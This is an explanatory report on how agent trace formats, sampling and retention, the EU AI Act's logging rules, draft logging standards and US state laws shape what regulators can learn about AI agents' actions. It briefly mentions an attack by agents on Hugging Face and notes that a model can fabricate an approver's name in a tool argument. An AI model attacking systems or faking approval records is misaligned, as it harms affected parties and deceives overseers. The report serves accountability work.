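# How telemetry standards shape what regulators of AI agents can see

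## What is an agent trace, and how can its format limit what a regulator sees?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as email, databases or code. Agents leave records of what they do. For the most part, engineers designed the format of these records to help them find faults and hold down running costs. A regulator or auditor may later want to use the same records to establish what an agent did and who allowed it. Whether they can do so depends partly on what information the format could hold, and partly on which recording features the company turned on and which records it kept.

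OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* describes a shared understanding of the word "agent" that shifts as the systems become more capable. For record-keeping, the useful part of any definition is the link to tools. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines agents as components built on a language model that reason or plan about a task and act towards an objective, including by invoking tools. It describes tools as functions that an agent can call through a structured interface.

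A tool call is one such request, together with its arguments (the values the agent passes, such as a recipient or an amount). The model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, recognises a request, such as one to send an email to a certain address, and carries it out. The tool call is a convenient place to make a record because it is where the model's text leads to an action.

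### From a run to a trace

Telemetry is the data that software emits about its own operation. It comes as logs (dated entries), metrics (numbers such as response times) and traces. According to *Traccia* (2026), a paper on a governance platform for AI systems, traces connect this data by putting scattered entries into chronological order.

The design is older than language models. A single Google search in 2010 could involve thousands of machines, and engineers who noticed a slow search often couldn't tell which service caused the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution. Each unit of work produces a span, a small record with a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that triggered it. All the spans from one request share a trace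 identifier, so a program can later collect them and rebuild the tree of linked spans, which is called a trace.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common tools and names for telemetry, uses the same structure. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each span can also carry attributes, which are pairs of a name and a value. For example, an online shop might attach the customer's number and the item added to the basket.

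Take an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails the result. In OpenTelemetry's vocabulary a short run would look roughly like this:

```
One trace: all five spans share a trace identifier

1. invoke_agent               the whole run; no parent, so it is the root
   |
   +-- 2. chat                the model decides to open the folder
   +-- 3. execute_tool        read_folder runs
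   +-- 4. chat                the model writes a summary and picks a recipient
   +-- 5. execute_tool        send_email runs
```

Spans 2 to 5 each point to span 1 as their parent. The comments on the right are for the reader, and a real trace need not contain anything like them. A trace's contents depend on its schema, the list of fields that a record may or must have, with their names, types and meanings. OpenTelemetry calls its agreed names and meanings semantic conventions, and they allow a program from one company to read a trace from another.

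A trace may record much less than a transcript, though the two are easily confused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines a transcript as the log containing the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls, and what the tools returned. A trace may contain all of that, or it may list only, say, five operations in order, with their durations and an error code if something failed.

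### From the event to the regulator's desk

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show what can go missing. A firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net. If a regulator hears about the email and wants the record, seven things have to go right for the regulator to get it.

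A tool call appears in the trace only if someone has instrumented the code by adding instructions that open a span when the tool runs. Libraries do part of this automatically, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to cover the remaining tools by hand. If nobody instrumented the mail tool, the trace stops at span 4 and looks like a complete run in which no email went out. Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate how many programs at Google supported tracing, because the tracing system could not detect programs that emitted no trace data.

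The schema must also have a field for the fact in question. The tool span in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the tool's name, arguments and result, among others, but none for the person who approved the call. A developer can invent an attribute for the approver, but an outsider would have to learn its name and meaning from the developer. Fields that engineers add for other reasons may not capture some facts. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild an agent's reasoning from the computational state that a system saves.

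The trace may also lack the recipient's address by default. The address is in the tool call's arguments, an opt-in field in OpenTelemetry that the software records only if the operator turns it on. The project has decent reasons to be wary of recording content, which is bulky, costs money to store, and may be private. Google made much the same choice in 2010, when its tracing system stored the names of the operations that programs requested from one another but not the data they passed.

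Operators often keep only a sample of traces, to save money and avoid slowing their services. The first production version of Google's tracing system kept on average 1 in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues defended sampling by arguing that any notable pattern in a busy service will turn up thousands of times. If the sampler picks traces independently at that rate, a fault that occurs 10,000 times leaves about ten traces, and the chance of missing it is below one in ten thousand. But an action an agent takes only once, such as emailing a newspaper, has a 99.9% chance of leaving no trace. Sigelman and colleagues also pointed out that a service with only dozens of requests a second can trace every one, so this is less of a concern for small deployments.

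How long the company keeps the data also matters. Google's developers wanted traces to stay available for at least two weeks, when its clusters were producing more than a terabyte of trace data a day even after sampling. Two weeks is ample time to diagnose a recent slowdown, but a complaint about a leaked document could easily take longer to arrive. Records can also be lost by accident. In one variant of Zhao's case, the firm loses an hour of a server's log during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether one email had approval.

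The regulator must be able to obtain the records that survive. At Zhao's firm, the relevant records come from three places: the operator supplies the agent's log, the identity team exports the permissions log, and the IT department exports the mail log. To get each record, a regulator has to know that it exists and have either a legal power to demand it or the firm's cooperation.

Finally, someone has to decode the trace, and its field names can change. OpenTelemetry renamed the field for the company that provides the model from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident record of agent runs, cites OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions as a living specification that had no tagged releases in August 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* instructs existing tools to keep emitting the older version unless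 the user chooses the new one, so that engineers' dashboards don't break. An investigator who searches only for the new field name will therefore miss traces that use the old one.

A request is also harder to follow when several agents handle it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which five agents each write their own log. To follow one request, an analyst has to join the logs of every agent it reached. As a remedy, the paper suggests passing the trace identifier from agent to agent.

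These filters act in series, so a later one cannot restore what an earlier one removed. A company that keeps every trace for ten years still cannot produce a recipient's address that its software never recorded. The format controls only some of these filters. The people who write a schema decide its fields, its defaults and how often the names change. Sampling and retention depend mostly on the operator's budget, and access depends on the law. The format has partial influence over instrumentation, since a convention can recommend that developers cover every tool but cannot make them do it.

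### Conventions, formal standards and templates

People use "standard" for documents that work in quite different ways. OpenTelemetry's conventions spread by adoption. Developers install libraries that emit fields with certain names, and after enough installations, everyone's software is built to use those names. The conventions can change quickly, and those for agents still have the status "Development".

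Committees draft and vote on formal standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or CEN-CENELEC, the paired European standards organisations. Both are developing AI logging standards. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, entered its current final-draft stage in August 2026, and that the European draft prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval in late September. A European standard can acquire legal weight that a convention lacks. If the European Commission requested the standard and cites it in the Official Journal, it is called a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

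Documentation templates are forms that people fill in. The best known is the model card, a short structured document about a model's purpose, training, tests and limits. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft set of templates, NIST AI 300-1, which covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that the draft therefore has no defined field for an approval step, which is part of the system around the model. Even a perfect template would contain nothing about 6 March, because it describes a product rather than an event. A completed template can still help a regulator interpret a trace by showing which model was supposed to be running.

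### The engineer, the auditor and the investigator

An engineer debugging a service wants to know what usually goes wrong and where the time goes. Sigelman and colleagues judged their tracing system mainly by how useful it was to developers and operations teams, and it did very well. The team behind Google's advertisement reviews estimated that trace data had helped it cut delays about a hundredfold. A sample of traces is enough for this work, and the traces can often omit content.

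An auditor starts from a claim and checks it against evidence. Zhao first narrows the firm's statement to a testable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had a person's prior approval for that recipient and that attachment. One email without approval contradicts the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. If that evidence is missing and no violation has come to light, the claim is undecidable. Auditors also take samples, but they want to draw them from a population they have reason to think complete. A tracing system that discards 1,023 of every 1,024 runs does not preserve that population.

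An accident investigator wants to know why a particular chain of events happened, however rare it was. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, but the data still missed some activity and the timestamps were reconstructed. A trace that recorded only operations and their durations would have been far less useful.

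This difference in needs underlies the worrying thesis that formats made for engineers limit what auditors and investigators can ever find out, even if nobody intends this. For example, a default that saves storage can also remove a recipient's address that an investigation later needs. By the time a regulator looks for the address, the default is years old and built into widely used software.

The format of the trace may matter less than it seems, because regulators can demand other records. Zhao's case gives this view some support. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logged the delivery to press@example.net. The authorization server, which issues permissions, held no approval that covered it. Both records came from outside the agent's telemetry, and an auditor would want them even with a good trace, because nobody can confirm from the agent's own log alone that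 it is complete. Investigators also ask for more than logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

Still, outside records are not always enough without the trace. In another variant of the case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, that record might have identified the sender without the trace. Other actions pass through no gateway, and Zhao observes that by default only the agent's own log records each of them. How much the format matters therefore depends on how many of an agent's actions leave a second record, and on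 whether anyone can match that record to the right agent and the right run.

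## What do laws require to be recorded, and who fills in the details?

A law can require companies to keep records that their engineers would never need for debugging. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logging for AI systems in its "high-risk" category, but the requirement is only a few lines long. Most of the detail will come from two technical standards, both of which still appeared to be drafts in early December 2026.

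The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a recruitment agent to a bank, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

### The logging duty in Article 12

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the basic rule that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This design rule requires the provider to build a system that can log, and separate articles cover keeping the logs.

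How much the system must log depends on its intended purpose. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists three uses the logs must serve. They must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in operation.

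These purposes are those of product-safety law, which covers whether a product on the market still behaves like the one that passed its checks. They do not include establishing who authorised a particular action, although a log kept for these purposes might well show it.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German association of electrical engineers, the log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result.

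The last item is close to the approver field that OpenTelemetry's tool span lacks. The EU's legislators could evidently specify a field for human review when they had a particular use in mind. They named no fields for any other high-risk system, so Article 12 does not expressly require those systems' logs to hold the arguments of a tool call or the name of an approver.

### Keeping the logs and handing them over

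Other articles settle how long companies keep records and who can see them.

| Provision | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
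| Article 21 | Provider | On a reasoned request from an authority, hand over documentation and give access to logs under its control |
| Article 74 | Provider | Give market surveillance authorities access to documentation and training and test data and, under stricter conditions, source code |
| Article 75a | Companies that the AI Office supervises | Retain data and documents when ordered to, and submit to inspections |

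Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce product rules. Article 21 mentions only providers, so to get a deployer's logs, an authority would have to rely on its own ordinary powers to demand documents and on the deployer's general duty to cooperate under Article 26(12).

Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months is the minimum, so some must be kept longer, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Enforcement can take much longer than six months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added Article 75a and gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If six months was a suitable period for a system, its provider could lawfully delete a log and then face an investigation into the same events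 four years later.

The AI Office can reduce this problem by ordering a company to retain any data the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order preserves only data that still exists when the company receives it, and the office has authority over only some companies. It supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, and AI built into very large online platforms. It does not supervise outside customers that deploy these systems. If a model developer sold its own recruitment agent to a bank, the AI Office could order the developer to preserve logs, but a national authority would supervise the bank.

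The retention duties also don't cover every relevant log. Articles 19 and 26(6) apply to logs that the AI system itself generates. In Zhao's case of the emailed attachment, the decisive records came from the mail gateway and the authorization server, and neither is obviously part of the AI system. On a literal reading, a firm could keep the agent's own log for the full six months and delete the two records an auditor would trust more.

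### When an agent counts as high-risk

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. An agent can qualify as high-risk through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. An agent can also qualify through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, access to public benefits, and parts of policing, border control and the courts.

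Annex III classifies systems by the purpose their provider intends. The number of tools a system can call and the time it runs without supervision do not matter in themselves. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that writes code, books travel or, like Zhao's, summarises a firm's documents and emails them usually is not, even though it could do considerable damage with a single message. The Act therefore does not require the firm in Zhao's case to have any agent log.

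A provider can also conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. The provider makes the assessment itself, but must document it and show it to authorities on request.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the customer often decides what they do. If a bank turns a general office assistant into a tool for screening applicants, Article 25 makes the bank the provider, with a provider's duties. The bank then needs to know how the assistant logs its actions. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service could remove that duty. The bank would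 then have to satisfy Article 12 with whatever logs it can collect from outside the system.

The Commission published draft guidance on high-risk classification in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends the high-risk category to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company could not then avoid the category by splitting recruitment among several agents that each do something harmless. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

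### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

Article 12 is not detailed enough for a programmer to know which events to log. The EU leaves those details to standards bodies, as it has long done for toys and machinery.

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, brings together experts from national standards bodies. A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. The committee then revises the text, which usually goes to a final vote before CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard.

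A published standard has no effect under the AI Act until it is cited in the Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements the standard covers. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that Annex Z of each standard maps the standard's clauses to those requirements.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may show in some other way that it complies with Article 12. An authority may also try to prove that a system breaches the Act even though it follows the standard. Most companies will probably still prefer the standard, since otherwise they would have to defend their own reading of a vague sentence.

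The standard matters more because few outsiders will check a system before it goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, assesses its own system and declares that it conforms.

The Act depends so much on these standards that their late arrival was a main reason for postponing its high-risk rules, according to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amending regulation does not change Article 12.

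Many agents will have even longer to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run without the required logging for as long as its design does not change significantly. Companies often replace the models inside their agents, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

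The Commission could fill in some of the details itself. It must issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements, including Article 12, and it can adopt "common specifications" where suitable standards are missing. But the 2026 amendments removed its power to impose a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

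### What the two draft standards require

The logging work is split between ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that provides the technical foundation, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that connects that foundation to the AI Act. Smith traces the split to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN try to avoid duplicating work.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, covers AI systems in every sector. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the system's automatic logs, a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would help an investigator who suspects that someone altered an agent or used it for the wrong job,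 but it would help less in a case like Zhao's, where the right version of the agent did the job it was built for and the question is whether anyone approved one email.

The provider decides what level of traceability is appropriate. It checks the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified against a table, which adds requirements for the more serious ones. If the harm could be irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For some systems this would be far longer than six months.

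The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. This could be very useful for agents, because a system could then log a missing approval. But the examples come mostly from industrial equipment and system monitoring, such as temperature readings, a device switching from on to off, processor use, prediction accuracy and security status. None of the example events is an agent calling a tool. Like the Act, the draft has separate clauses for remote biometric identification, which cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review results.

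ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went out for a vote in November 2025, comes closer to describing a log. An entry can include:

- the time of the event
- an identifier for the component, user or observer that generated the entry
- a code for the type of event
- the content, such as an input or an output
- a marker of severity

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so the items marked "can" in that list are optional. Even the timestamp is only recommended. The logging system must be able to connect related events only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. OpenTelemetry's traces link related events by design.

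An annex gives an information model, a worked example of the data structure a log could use. The annex is "informative", so a provider can comply with the standard without using it. VDE's summary confirms that the draft imposes no fixed schema. Two providers could both comply and still produce logs so different that no single program can read both.

The draft has a clause on the information that logs must contain. According to VDE's summary, it covers error codes and messages, their severity, what the system did to recover, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An engineer would want much of this after a technical failure, but there was no such failure in Zhao's case, because the mail tool ran and the message arrived. Other parts of the draft cover more than failures, with triggers for logging that include a user's request, the outcome of that request,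 and human oversight.

The provider must consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which are relevant, and which of those it should log. Suppose the recruitment agent emails an applicant's file to the wrong address. The log would probably contain the recipient if the provider's risk assessment covered leaks of personal data, but if the assessment dealt only with biased rankings, the log might hold every applicant's score and no email addresses.

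This approach makes sense because the same standard has to work for a medical scanner and a credit-scoring program, and a single list of events would suit neither. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft also points out that developers often cannot know what is worth logging until a system is in use, and that logging costs money and can slow a system down. A fixed list written in 2025 might also have included little about agents.

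The weakness is that the company under investigation will have chosen which evidence to record, based on its own forecast of what could go wrong. Investigations often begin because something happened that nobody forecast. The drafts offer some protection against this. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for choosing events, describe any limits due to privacy or storage, and specify the log's data structures. An authority can demand that documentation under Article 21. It could then learn what the field names mean, and that the provider left out recipients' addresses and why, but the addresses would still be missing from the log.

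Neither standard appears to have been published since September 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, still described ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on 5 December. The European draft is further behind. According to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's page for the project, its enquiry opened on 28 May and was due to close on 27 July. CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. Publication then would leave about six months before the Annex III rules apply for the Commission to cite the standard and for providers to build their logging around the final text.

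### The price of reading a standard

The AI Act and OpenTelemetry's conventions are free to read online, but standards bodies sell their documents, partly to pay for writing them. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the draft prEN 18229-1, costs €90.50 for 24 pages. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its edition of the ISO/IEC draft, starts at €105.20. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a finished standard, costs 181 Swiss francs.

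A regulator or a large company can easily afford this. The price is most likely to put off academics, journalists and small developers, who might otherwise have noticed a missing field while there was still time to add it. The cost also grows because standards refer to one another. The European logging draft makes parts of three other documents binding on anyone who follows it: ISO/IEC 24970 and two separate standards, one on risk management and one on quality management. One online shop offers a free preview of the European draft, but the preview ends before the clauses on which events to log.

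The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The Court annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people's interest in knowing the law overrode those commercial interests.

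The judgment was about requests for documents that the Commission holds. The court did not order standards bodies to put their work online or decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. Its reasoning also depends on the legal effects of citation in the Official Journal, so the judgment is unlikely to help someone who wants to read a draft while the committee can still change it. It is also unclear how far the reasoning would extend to a document like ISO/IEC 24970 if the Commission cited only the European standard that refers to it.

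### State laws on frontier developers

American state laws instead regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, regardless of what anyone uses those models for.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Each report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law specifies no log format and no fields for an agent's actions, so each developer decides what evidence to keep to support the description. The threshold for reporting is also high. It covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and an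 agent's email to a newspaper would fall well short of that.

Under California's one retention requirement, a developer that removes sensitive passages from its published documents must keep the full versions for five years. But those documents describe the company's policies and models, so they would not show what an agent did on a particular day.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, build on similar duties. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, which may improve record-keeping more than the incident reports do. An auditor who has to check whether a developer followed its own framework will ask for evidence, and a developer that expects this has a reason to log more. That incentive applies to the developer's own operations, not to those of a bank or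 law firm that merely deploys an agent.

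## What do the common tracing conventions record about an agent by default?

Since neither the AI Act nor the two draft standards specify the fields of an agent's log, a company's records will often consist of whatever its tracing software emits. Much of that software follows OpenTelemetry, which publishes semantic conventions, libraries that create spans, and a protocol for sending spans to storage. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) describes OpenTelemetry as the standard way for applications to emit telemetry, and reports that it graduated in May 2026 from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the open-source foundation that hosts it.

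By default, a trace of an agent that refunds a customer €4,800 shows that the refund tool ran, when it ran and for how long. It leaves out the amount, the customer and the reason. The operator can switch on fields that would usually record all three, but the conventions have no field for who approved the refund.

### The spans in an agent's run

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that a dining table arrived broken. The agent looks up the shop's refund policy, decides to return the full price of €4,800, and calls the refund tool. With every step instrumented, the trace would look roughly like this:

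```
invoke_agent support_agent         the whole run
|
+-- chat                           the model decides to look up the policy
+-- retrieval refund_policies      a search finds the relevant document
+-- chat                           the model decides to refund EUR 4,800
+-- execute_tool issue_refund      the shop's software sends the refund
+-- chat                           the model writes a reply to the customer
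```

OpenTelemetry calls each request to a model an inference, and `chat` is a common name for the operation. An inference span has fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which can differ. It also has fields for settings, the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of tokens, the chunks of text by which providers usually charge. The provider's name can be wrong because several hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a library may record `openai` when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry warns that the value reflects only the library's best knowledge.

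The `invoke_agent` span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version. The version could be useful months later, because the shop may have rewritten the agent's instructions by then. Release v1.41.0 of the conventions, current in May 2026, split this span into one variant for agents that run as a remote service and another for agents that run inside the company's own program. The second variant has no fields for token usage or the server's address, according to the release notes reproduced in GitHub's *feat(semconv): update dependency open-telemetry/semantic-conventions to v1.41.1* (2026).

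Some tools run as separate programs that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting models to tools and data. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes MCP spans for both ends of such a connection. The agent's side passes the trace identifier with its request, so the tool's spans can join the same trace. If the shop's refund tool worked this way, the trace could continue into the refund service and show what happened there. That requires both sides to have instrumented their code, and an outside company that runs the tool may well not share its half of the trace.

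The conventions now also include spans for planning steps and operations on an agent's memory. These spans describe only what the instrumented software did and, as Wang points out, do not expose a model's private reasoning.

### Required, recommended and opt-in fields

OpenTelemetry gives each field a requirement level. A library that follows the conventions must fill in required fields on every span, and conditionally required fields whenever their condition holds, such as an error type when an operation fails. It should normally fill in recommended fields if the values are readily available, and should leave out opt-in fields unless the operator asks for them.

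The main fields of four spans are:

| Span | Required | Conditionally required | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Operation name, provider | Model requested, conversation ID, error type | Model that answered, token counts, settings, reason for stopping | Input and output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `invoke_agent`, remote | Operation name, provider | Agent's name, ID and version, conversation ID, error type | Token counts, settings, reason for stopping | Chat history |
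| `retrieval` | Operation name | Data source ID, provider, error type | Server address | Query text, documents found |
| `execute_tool` | Operation name, tool name | Error type | Call ID, tool's type and description | Arguments, result |

Until v1.41.0, the conventions only recommended recording the tool's name. A library could follow them and still write a tool span whose only attribute was `gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool`, which shows that the agent used a tool but not which one. OpenTelemetry's stated reason for the change was that a tool span needs the tool's name for its title. The earlier text already gave titles the form `execute_tool issue_refund`, so most older traces probably also show which tool ran.

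Tool definitions, which describe the tools a model could have called, are a partial exception to the opt-in rule. They can be long, and OpenTelemetry used to recommend against recording them by default. Release v1.41.0 provides for a simplified version when the operator has left content capture off. Even a bare list might show an investigator whether the shop's agent had a tool for asking a manager before it paid.

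### The refund under two settings

By default, a library that fills in every required and recommended field would write something like this for the refund. The shop and all values are invented.

```
execute_tool issue_refund

trace ID                    9c41e7...        same on every span of the run
span ID                     52bd08...
parent span ID              e1a6f3...        the invoke_agent span
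start                       2026-03-12 10:14:07.212
end                         2026-03-12 10:14:07.655
status                      unset            no error reported

gen_ai.operation.name       execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name            issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_81
gen_ai.tool.type            function
gen_ai.tool.description     Refund a customer's order
```

A refund of €48, or one to the wrong customer, would produce the same attributes apart from the call's identifier. An investigator could still use the span's timestamp, which gives the time to the millisecond. If the payment company's records contain a single refund at that moment, it is probably the one the span recorded. Neighbouring spans show which model the software used and that the agent searched the refund policies first.

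With every opt-in field on, the trace becomes much more informative:

```
execute_tool issue_refund         everything above, plus:
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments      {"order": "T-20931", "amount": 4800,
                                   "currency": "EUR", "reason": "arrived broken"}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result         {"status": "accepted", "refund_id": "R-5512"}

chat                              the call in which the model chose the refund
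  gen_ai.system_instructions      the shop's instructions to the agent
  gen_ai.input.messages           the conversation so far, with the complaint
  gen_ai.output.messages          the model's request to run issue_refund
  gen_ai.tool.definitions         the tools the model could choose from

retrieval refund_policies
  gen_ai.retrieval.query.text     refund for damaged furniture
  gen_ai.retrieval.documents      [{"id": "policy_14", "score": 0.93}]
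```

The amount now appears in both the model's output message, which contains the arguments the model generated, and the tool span, which contains the arguments the tool received. If the model had generated €480 and the tool had received €4,800, an investigator could tell that the software between them introduced the error.

Four facts that a regulator would probably want still have no field of their own:

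| Missing fact | Closest evidence in the full trace | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the refund | A message such as "go ahead", if anyone typed one | Whether the writer was a manager or the customer |
| Which policy was in force | The policy text that the software passed to the model | Whether that text was current, and what limits the payment software applied |
| Whose authority the agent used | The agent's name and version | Whose permissions it had, and whether they covered €4,800 |
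| The effect on the customer's account | The result "accepted" | Whether the money arrived, and whether it arrived only once |

A developer might try to fill the first gap by giving the refund tool an `approved_by` argument. The name would then appear in the trace, but the model would have supplied it, and a model can write a manager's name even if no manager has seen the request. The entry would be weak evidence of approval unless the software that collected the approval added the name itself.

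The tool's result is similarly limited. It contains only what the tool sent back, and a payment system may accept a refund and then reject it the next day. The shop's accounts and the bank's records are better evidence of where the money went. The refund identifier in the result, which the default settings omit, would make those records much easier to find.

### Why the content is off by default

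OpenTelemetry cites privacy, bulk, storage costs and regulation, and notes that people allowed to see operational data are not always allowed to see user data.

These are reasonable concerns in the refund case. A complaint about a broken table could easily include a home address, bank details, or a remark about an injury the table caused. Engineers use trace dashboards every day to watch for slow services, and most of them don't need to read any of this. A shop that copied each conversation into its tracing system would create a second store of personal data to secure and eventually delete.

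A trace that includes message content can be much larger than the conversation itself, because software often sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, and the field for input messages records all of it each time. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation is 20,000 tokens long, but the 20 inference spans together hold 210,000. OpenTelemetry also warns that the content may exceed the size limits of the services that store traces.

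OpenTelemetry became more cautious over time about capturing prompts and completions. An early version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed libraries to capture them as long as users could turn this off. A later version advised against capturing user input and model output by default. Release v1.41.0 applied the same caution to ordinary software. It made the text of queries in GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, an opt-in field because it can be sensitive and very long. These changes suggest a general wariness about text that users write, and give no sign that anyone wanted to hide what agents do.

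Still, the default treats all arguments alike. An amount and a currency take up a few bytes and reveal much less than a complaint, but they share a single field with everything else the tool receives, so a library that leaves out the arguments also leaves out the €4,800. The shop's developers could copy the amount into a custom attribute, but they would have to think of doing so before anyone needed it.

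According to the AI company TinyFish, the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` controls whether message content is recorded. The company considers the default reasonable for debugging but argues that accountability needs more, including a field for human approval and a link from that approval to the action it authorised. Without the link, a record that a manager approved "a refund" at 10:13 would be weak evidence that the manager approved a particular refund if the agent issued three in the following minute.

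### What sampling does to rare harms

If the shop keeps a random 5% of its traces, the refund has a 95% chance of leaving none, whichever fields are on.

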